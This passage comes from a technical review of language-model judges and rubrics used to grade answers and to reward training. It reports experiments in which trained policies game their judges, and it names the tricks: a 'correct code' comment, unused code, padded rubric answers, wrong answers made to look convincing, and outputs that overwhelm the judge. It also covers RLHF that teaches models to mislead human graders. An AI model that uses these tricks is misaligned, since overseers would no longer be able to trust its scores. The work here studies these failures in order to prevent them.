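| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges were reasonably reliable only on questions they could answer themselves. With an expert's answer in the prompt, agreement on the questions they couldn't answer rose to about the same level as on the others, or higher (last column), which suggests that those questions weren't harder to grade. The judges could compare a response with the right answer but couldn't work out that answer themselves. Having a judge write its own reference first didn't solve this, because its reference would contain the same mistake.

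The experts saw the human-written reference while grading, which may have raised their agreement with judges that saw the same text. But the improvement is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

A model can write the reference answers if a person checks that they are correct. Krumdick and colleagues compared several references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed as correct, and the margins of error of these two figures overlap. The check matters because the researchers found that 15 of the GPT-4 references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

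Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, so an irrelevant reference did little harm. Agreement fell to 0.21 when an expert had edited the reference to contain a mistake. Such a reference looks like a proper answer to the question, and the judges rejected many correct responses for not matching it. In a few cases, however, a judge identified the mistake and accepted the correct response.

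### When the reference contradicts what the judge has learned

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges overrule a reference in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to another question with the same type of answer. For example, the reference for the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of volcanoes.

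Each judge then graded two sentences, one giving the true answer and one giving the swapped answer. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference, so a judge given the swapped reference was supposed to accept the false sentence and reject the true one.

Most of the thirteen judges did this badly. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

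These accuracies combine two kinds of error, which the paper's appendix reports separately. The table shows what six of the judges accepted when the reference was wrong.

| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 92.7% | 76.0% |
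| Qwen-3-30B-think | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. It accepted true and false answers at almost the same rate, so its discrimination was about zero, whether measured against the reference or the truth. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer much more often than the false one, so they were partly grading from their own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think usually accepted both. Only GPT-5 followed the instructions almost exactly.

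Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following the reference. Their data support this for models that don't reason at length before giving a verdict. On the same random swaps, Qwen-2.5's loss of accuracy grew from 42.3 points with 7 billion parameters to 57.6 points with 72 billion. A larger model knows more science, so more of its knowledge can conflict with a wrong reference.

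The claim is weaker for models trained to reason at length. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the reasoning version lost 13.8. The 4-billion-parameter versions lost 44.3 and 40.0 points respectively, so reasoning helped a lot only in the larger model. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Three reasoning models are too few to separate the effects of size, training and general ability. Still, GPT-5 was the newest judge in the study, and its results suggest the problem isn't a fundamental limit of language-model judges.

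Asking an older model, GPT-4o, to explain itself before giving a verdict instead raised its loss on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers read 50 of the explanations in which this prompt had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the judge had used outside knowledge. In one question, about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference had been changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge noted that the reference was wrong, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the candidate that said Bing Russell. Explicitly telling the judge to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

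Other results suggest that the loss comes from a conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers chose questions that a judge had got wrong and used its own wrong answer as the new reference. It was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, on which a model's knowledge is probably weaker.

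Errors in real answer keys are rarely as absurd as "126 campuses". Plausible swaps resemble real errors more closely, and judges followed them more often. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the false answers that matched a plausible wrong reference and only 6.3% of the true answers. A judge is more likely to overrule a reference when the reference is absurd and the judge can answer the question correctly without it. Neither condition holds for a subtle error in a long derivation, which helps explain why the judges of physics exams described earlier mostly deferred to false solutions.

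### Should a judge overrule a wrong key?

Lee and colleagues would count the judge's rejection of Bing Russell in the Mowgli example as a failure. Krumdick and colleagues, who compare verdicts with the truth, would count it as correct, because the two groups disagree about what the score should mean.

A judge that overrules the key makes the score hard to interpret if the score is supposed to measure agreement with the key. Two judges with different knowledge would grade the same response differently, and the total wouldn't show how often each had overruled the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a model answers every question correctly. A judge that always follows the key gives the model 95%. A judge that overrules half of the wrong keys, and accepts the true answer each time, gives it 97.5%. The second figure is closer to the model's actual accuracy, but replacing the judge would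 change the score without any change in the model's answers.

If the score is meant to measure correctness, overruling the reference helps only when the reference is wrong and the judge accepts the true answer. On the random swaps, GPT-4o usually didn't accept the true answer. Overruling can also make a correct reference useless. The main reason to supply a reference is to grade questions the judge can't answer, and on those questions a judge that trusts its own answer will reject correct responses.

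A judge that follows the reference answer as closely as GPT-5 does avoids these problems, but its grades reproduce every error in the reference. The previous section describes how such errors affect scores and training.

It is better to ask the judge for two separate outputs, a verdict on whether the answer matches the key and a warning if the key looks wrong. People can then review the flagged keys and correct them for every model at once. The score still measures agreement with the key, and the judge's knowledge still helps to find errors in the key. The judge won't catch all of them, since it can't flag a mistake that it would make itself.

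### Training a model against a judge with the key

In training, the most obvious use for such a judge is to catch right answers that a rule checker wrongly rejects. Huang and colleagues' hybrid grader, described at the start, shows the judge only the answers that the rule checker rejected. On stored answers, the hybrid raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points over the rule checker alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

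The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each grader. Training with the rule checker alone raised the model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. Training with the hybrid, whose judge was an unmodified model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised it to 57.3. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time, but training longer with the rule checker alone didn't close the gap.

The judge in a hybrid can only add acceptances, so its mistakes all increase the number of wrong answers that earn a reward. This is how a policy could earn rewards for a lone bracket in the run described earlier. The judge in that run was the same small model after fine-tuning. The table compares it with general-verifier, another fine-tuned judge of the same size that other researchers had released. The last two rows come from separate runs on other training data. The science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set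 of graduate-level questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rule checker alone | Hybrid with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge | Hybrid with general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The policy exploited the first judge on all three sets of training data. On the science questions, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 200 rounds, and the model ended up slightly worse than before training. The maths figures come from the best point in each run, so they understate how much performance a developer would lose by trusting the rising reward and continuing to train.

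General-verifier was also fine-tuned and wrote out its reasoning, yet the researchers saw no sign that the policy exploited it, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge exploitable. General-verifier was much more accurate on stored answers than the judge that was exploited, but accuracy alone can't explain the difference, because the unmodified judge was the least accurate of the three and wasn't exploited either.

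Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning may be safer. Huang and colleagues repeated the maths training with one such judge, xVerify-3B. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout, and the policy's score on a set of competition problems was still rising at the end. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to sway the judge, and that training only on verdicts teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features of the text. This is plausible, but xVerify-3B was also twice the size of the judge that failed and had different training data, so one successful run can't show that the direct verdict was the cause.

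Judges that give a verdict directly may also be somewhat less accurate. On the *VerifyBench* questions, xVerify-3B marked 90.4% of the responses correctly, compared with 95.8% for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. The judges that best followed a swapped reference all reason at length. A developer may have to choose between a judge that makes fewer mistakes and one whose mistakes are harder for a policy to find.

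Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several judges and found that the more accurate ones produced larger gains, while weak ones could make the policy worse. This result can be reconciled with the finding that better accuracy on stored answers doesn't protect a training run. Their judges ranged from 61% accuracy, not far above guessing, to 95%, and accuracy matters a great deal across such a wide range. Among judges that are already fairly good, the policy's ability to find wrong answers that the judge still accepts can matter more.

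Policies have also found such errors outside maths and science questions. *Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents and describes an agent trained against the benchmark's grader, which relies partly on a judge. The agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong actions. Adding a check on the style of the outputs stopped the problem.

A training run without such a failure doesn't prove that the judge is sound. In separate tests, Huang and colleagues found that judges given a correct reference sometimes accepted replies with no content. The unmodified judge that had worked well in their hybrid did so too, and they suspect that the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was too weak to discover this during training.

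## Language-model judges that have no reference answer

Most questions that people ask AI systems have no reference answer. Developers can still show a judge the question and a candidate answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The judge can solve the problem itself and compare the two answers, or it can go by whether the candidate answer looks right. Solving the problem takes more computation, and an ordinary prompt doesn't ensure that the judge does it.

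Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 14 boxes of 12 and sells 9 pencils. It outputs "14 × 12 = 158, and 158 − 9 = 149." The correct answer is 159, because 14 × 12 is 168. But the answer uses the right operations in the right order, its subtraction is correct, and 149 is a believable number of pencils. Repeating the multiplication would expose the error, but a judge that goes by the answer's general form may well accept it.

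A language-model judge with no reference answer is still grading by resemblance, although its prompt contains no example. Its training included a huge number of worked solutions, from which it learned what they usually look like. Its verdict depends partly on how well the candidate fits that pattern.

Plausibility is often a good guide, since correct answers usually look correct. When Yeadon and colleagues had five judges mark answers to 771 university exam questions without giving them solutions, the ranking still correlated above 0.6 with the ranking by the people who had set the questions. Plausibility is less reliable when an error leaves the general form of an answer intact. A judge may give too many marks even when it identifies such an error, as happened with the key mistake in two of the student solutions discussed in *RealMath-Eval* (2026).

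### Length, formatting and comments in code

Some features unrelated to correctness affect a judge's verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured several of these effects in five models from 2024 and 2025. The two responses in each test pair had equivalent content, so a fair judge would call a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer response minus the share for the other.

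| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Headings and bullet points had the largest effect on most judges. They might make a response easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. The two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the difference is large.

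The preference for length is less uniform than older studies suggested, and the order of the two responses, once a well-known problem, hardly mattered. All five judges also did well when length was a sign of quality, choosing a complete response over a copy that broke off early at least 88% of the time.

Code gives a cleaner test because running a program shows whether it works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 problems in five programming languages, and changed them in ways that don't affect what they do. One such change, adding the comment "correct code" at the top, raised the share of incorrect Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 36.9% to 49.0%, and the share that Llama-3.1-70B accepted from 16.5% to 41.9%.

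The comment also raised the acceptance of correct programs, from 84.7% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 49.0% to 83.3% for Llama. GPT-4o's discrimination therefore fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, and Llama's rose from 0.33 to 0.41. If every program carried the comment, the judges would distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones about as well as before. The comment does harm when only some programs carry it, or when a policy learns during training to add it because it earns more reward.

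Unused code had a similar effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%, after the researchers added eight functions that the program never calls. Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict weakened most of the biases but didn't remove them. The "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 with the ordinary prompt.

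### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have often reported that language-model judges favor their own text. The usual evidence is that a judge picks its own answer even when the other answer is better. But a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognize the right answer, so it could pick the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than that rival's. A judge that truly prefers its own text should vote for its own answer more often than for the replacement.

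On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so it showed almost no self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' wrong answers 42.1%, a real difference of 23.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons that repeated four earlier studies, the judges' general errors accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Most of the models were from 2024, and some of the larger ones had few wrong answers to compare (58 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU).

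The cause of the remainder is unclear. One theory is that judges favour text they find predictable, and their own text is the most predictable to them. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, predictability correlated only weakly with the judge's preference, at around 0.3 to 0.4 in absolute value. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some self-preference remained among outputs a judge found about equally predictable, and that it was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own.

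Hiding the author's name may not help much either. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labelling identical text as the judge's own or another model's changed the text's score. But in a medical comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. For grading correctness, the larger problem is probably that the judge can't recognise a wrong answer.

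### Training a model against its own verdicts

In training, a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge rates as plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, and trained the model to make the accepted ones more probable. After two rounds, the model answered 1,319 new questions. A separate program compared its final answers with the dataset's answers, which neither the judge nor the training used.

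Zhou deliberately kept the policy weak by turning off its reasoning mode and asking for a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. This lowered its accuracy to 20.9%, compared with 76% to 88% for Qwen3 models that could reason at length. The low accuracy left many wrong answers that could become more convincing.

The answers became more convincing to the judge but no more accurate. Averaged over three runs, the share that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

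Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers had changed. The wrong answers it accepted from after training had a tidy structure but wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter on average, so padding can't explain the increase.

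Zhou also repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy no longer grew, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards, not the training method.

A similar inflation appears when a developer uses the judge only to select answers, without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected the programs that the same model rated highest. With one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the hidden tests. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

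### How accepted mistakes inflate the pass rate

The pass rate *p* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, the accepted answers consist of a share *a* × TPR that are right and a share (1 − *a*) × FPR that are wrong, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates:

*p* = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR

Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209, and as a judge it had a true positive rate of 0.964 and a false positive rate of 0.651. This gives

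*p* = 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

which matches the observed rate. Even at this stage, about 72% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong. In the run with the mildest effect, training then raised the false positive rate to 0.906 and left the other two numbers almost unchanged.

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and accuracy:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR)

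The gap grows with every wrong answer the judge accepts and shrinks with every right answer it rejects. The gap is at most 1 − *a*, because FPR can't exceed 1 and the subtracted term can't be negative.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
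| Qwen3-4B, maths with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Every setting must obey the bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but the table shows how close the weak policies came to it. At high accuracy, the gap is small because there are few wrong answers to accept, so it doesn't show that the judge had become reliable. In the maths setting with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

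### Why a panel of judges shares the fault

A natural response is to accept an answer only if several judges from different companies all accept it. Zhou tried this on the answers Qwen3-4B had learned to write. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
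| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy trained only against Qwen3-4B, but its wrong answers became more convincing to every judge. The strict panel still accepted 55% of them (65% on average over three runs), and the panel's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

If the three judges made mistakes independently, the panel's false positive rate would be the product of their individual rates. Before training, that product was 24%, but the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers. After training, the product was 47% and the panel accepted 55%. By then, the individual judges were accepting so many wrong answers that the panel would have been unsafe even if their mistakes had been independent.

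The judges' mistakes can coincide when some wrong answers look better than others. Suppose half of all wrong answers look good, and each of three judges accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of wrong answers. But all three accept 0.8³, or 51%, of the good-looking ones and 0.2³, or 1%, of the others, which averages 26%. If training teaches a policy to write only good-looking wrong answers, the panel's false positive rate rises to 51%, even though the judges haven't changed.

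The same reasoning applies to a majority vote, and to any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. If answers become more plausible to every judge, these rules accept more of them.

Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge not used in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

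Judges share mistakes even when nobody is training against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The effective number of independent votes among *k* judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

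All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may have occurred because the judges understood the labels differently from the people. Even when all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time.

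*SynthAVE* (2026) similarly reports that 21 judge configurations that checked product data were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel beat each of its members, while Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

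### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the candidate as correct only if the two matched. In the pencil example, the judge would have to write 159 and would then see that 149 is different. This lowered the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate throughout.

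The test had 128 questions and about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one answer. But a larger test gave nearly the same result. Qwen3-4B answered all 1,319 questions without seeing the candidates, and its answers matched 97% of the correct candidates and only 1.0% of the trained policy's wrong ones.

The method works because a judge that has independently reached its own answer can accept a wrong candidate only if it made the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason, so its false positive rate could be at most about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ.

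When this kind of verdict served as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The method prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate answer anchors the judge to it, and that committing to an answer first prevents this. Some of the improvement may simply come from having more room to calculate. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to return only scores and an explanation. In a later set of runs, the replacement that solved the problems had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048 tokens. Testing an ordinary judge with the same allowance would show how much of the benefit comes from the order of the steps.

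The improvement was smaller on the coding problems, where judges could write much more. Among 16 candidate programs, committing to a solution first reduced Qwen3-8B's gap between verdicts and test results from 0.38 to 0.23. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of its own solutions were wrong. A judge that commits to a solution first is in effect writing its own reference answer, which can mislead it on questions it can't solve, as Krumdick and colleagues also found.

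### When plausibility does less damage

Zhou's main result depends on an unusual setup in which the same model could solve few problems as the policy, because its reasoning was turned off, but nearly all of them as the judge. A developer working at the limit of a model's ability would more often have a judge that can't solve the problem either. That judge would still be easy to fool, but asking it to answer the problem before grading would help much less.

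The training experiments also used small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and mostly tasks whose one short answer a program can match. An essay or a business plan has no such answer for the judge to commit to. Not every run failed. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose well above its starting point in three of five runs and stayed about the same or fell slightly in the other two.

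A strict judge helps, but a low false positive rate at the start doesn't guarantee a low one after training. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong maths answers, and training had a weaker effect in that case. Qwen3-8B started with a lower false positive rate than Qwen3-4B (44% compared with 65%) but ended with a higher one (93%).

Current models can judge short programs very well. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review Python and Java programs without a reference answer. They accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, which gives a discrimination of about 0.95. Their complaints also revealed defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check of the labels, so a judge without a reference can find mistakes in the data as well.

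These results show that the errors found in older judges are not inevitable. But the programs were short solutions to well-known exercises, which the reviewers could probably have written themselves. Also, nobody had trained a policy to produce incorrect programs that the reviewers would accept.

### When people are the graders

People who can't easily check an answer also have to rely partly on how convincing it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained for human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

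The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one trained on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only a few simple tests.

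Then 35 people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
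| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. The trained model's arguments about the stories were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

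For a while this was a leading example of ordinary training that teaches a model to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The reward models in the story task never received the story. The policy received only the opening, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that. Since the policy couldn't learn to answer most questions correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers against the story, persuasiveness was the main thing training could reward.

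Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward increased, so the choice of model also mattered. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people.

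The original measurements still show that people who had access to the story, but little time to read it, accepted more wrong answers after the training. This result is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because a competent developer would normally give the policy and the reward model the text they need. The critics still consider the underlying risk plausible.

Later work has found related effects in other setups. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs, whether their arguments were honest or invented. Fabrication and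 other misleading behaviour increased substantially. The models became better behaved and more persuasive when they were given explicit guidance on persuasive strategies, a better starting point and a reward that also counted honest conduct.

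## Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

A judge that rates a whole answer at once may go mostly by how convincing the answer is. A rubric gives the judge narrower questions, which are easier to settle, and people can see what earns marks. But most criteria in current rubrics describe something the answer should contain, so a policy can often raise its score by writing more.

Experts write some rubrics by hand. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met. Having experts write rubrics is too expensive for most training sets, so developers usually have a language model write them, often from a reference answer.

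In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question with its reference answer and told it to write 7 to 20 criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and 8 in total for showing the steps, using the patient's data and interpreting a test result. It subtracts 1 point for giving the full amount without a warning. The dose criterion restates the reference answer, so if the reference dose is wrong, the rubric rewards the wrong dose.

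### From marks to a reward

The judge usually receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these marks into a reward as follows. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *g*ₖ be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

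*R* = [Σ₊ *w*ₖ *g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ| (1 − *g*ₖ)] / Σ |*w*ₖ|

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. An answer earns points for each wanted item it contains and for each unwanted item it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. A short answer says only to hold it under cool running water, which is correct. A padded answer covers everything on the rubric but also gives the wrong dose for a painkiller.

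| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says to cover it loosely | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a false dose | −2 | 2 (avoided) | 0 |
| Reward | | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 |

The padded answer wins although it is the only one that could harm someone. Its two extra items are worth 5 points, so the short answer would win only if the penalty for the false dose were larger than 5. If the rubric did not list the false dose, the padded answer would get a perfect score and the short one 0.50. HealthBench's rule subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive points alone. It gives the short answer 0.50 and the padded one 0.80, and it always ranks answers to the same question in the same order as the formula above.

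The bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness. An answer that gives only "about 150 mEq" gets 6 of 23 points, or 0.26. An answer that meets every other criterion but recommends 300 mEq gets 18, or 0.78. A complete answer with the right dose still scores highest, but the rubric gives many more points for the surrounding material than for the dose.

### What rubrics improve

Despite this, training with rubrics often works better than training on a judge's overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

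| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with the reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. In the three rubric runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. A single rating worked better overall than adding up separate marks, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to choose well. Using the same general criteria for every question, which is also one way to use a constitution, did worse than using criteria written for each question.

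GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy could also raise these scores by learning what that judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives better evidence because it is multiple choice, so padding an answer doesn't help. On that test, training with rubrics led to scores up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall ratings.

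The penalties seem to have contributed little. In a separate comparison, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% when all the "pitfall" criteria were removed. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for everyday requests. For each of 130,000 instructions, a model read several responses of varying quality and wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail. The same model then scored responses on each question, with help from a short program for questions that code could answer. In one example, when the judge gave only an overall score, it gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of incoherent fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95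 and the fragments 0.

Checklist training was the only method tested that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. But the paper's title is too broad, because Skywork, a leading reward model, raised Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it only to 36.2%. Checklists did better when instructions contained several explicit requirements. On FollowBench, which tests such instructions, the average share of responses that met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with checklists and fell to 69.5% with Skywork.

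In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To counter this, the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without excess material.

Rubrics can also supplement a real check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which checking answers to closed questions and grading open ones with rubrics worked better than either method alone.

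### Criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met

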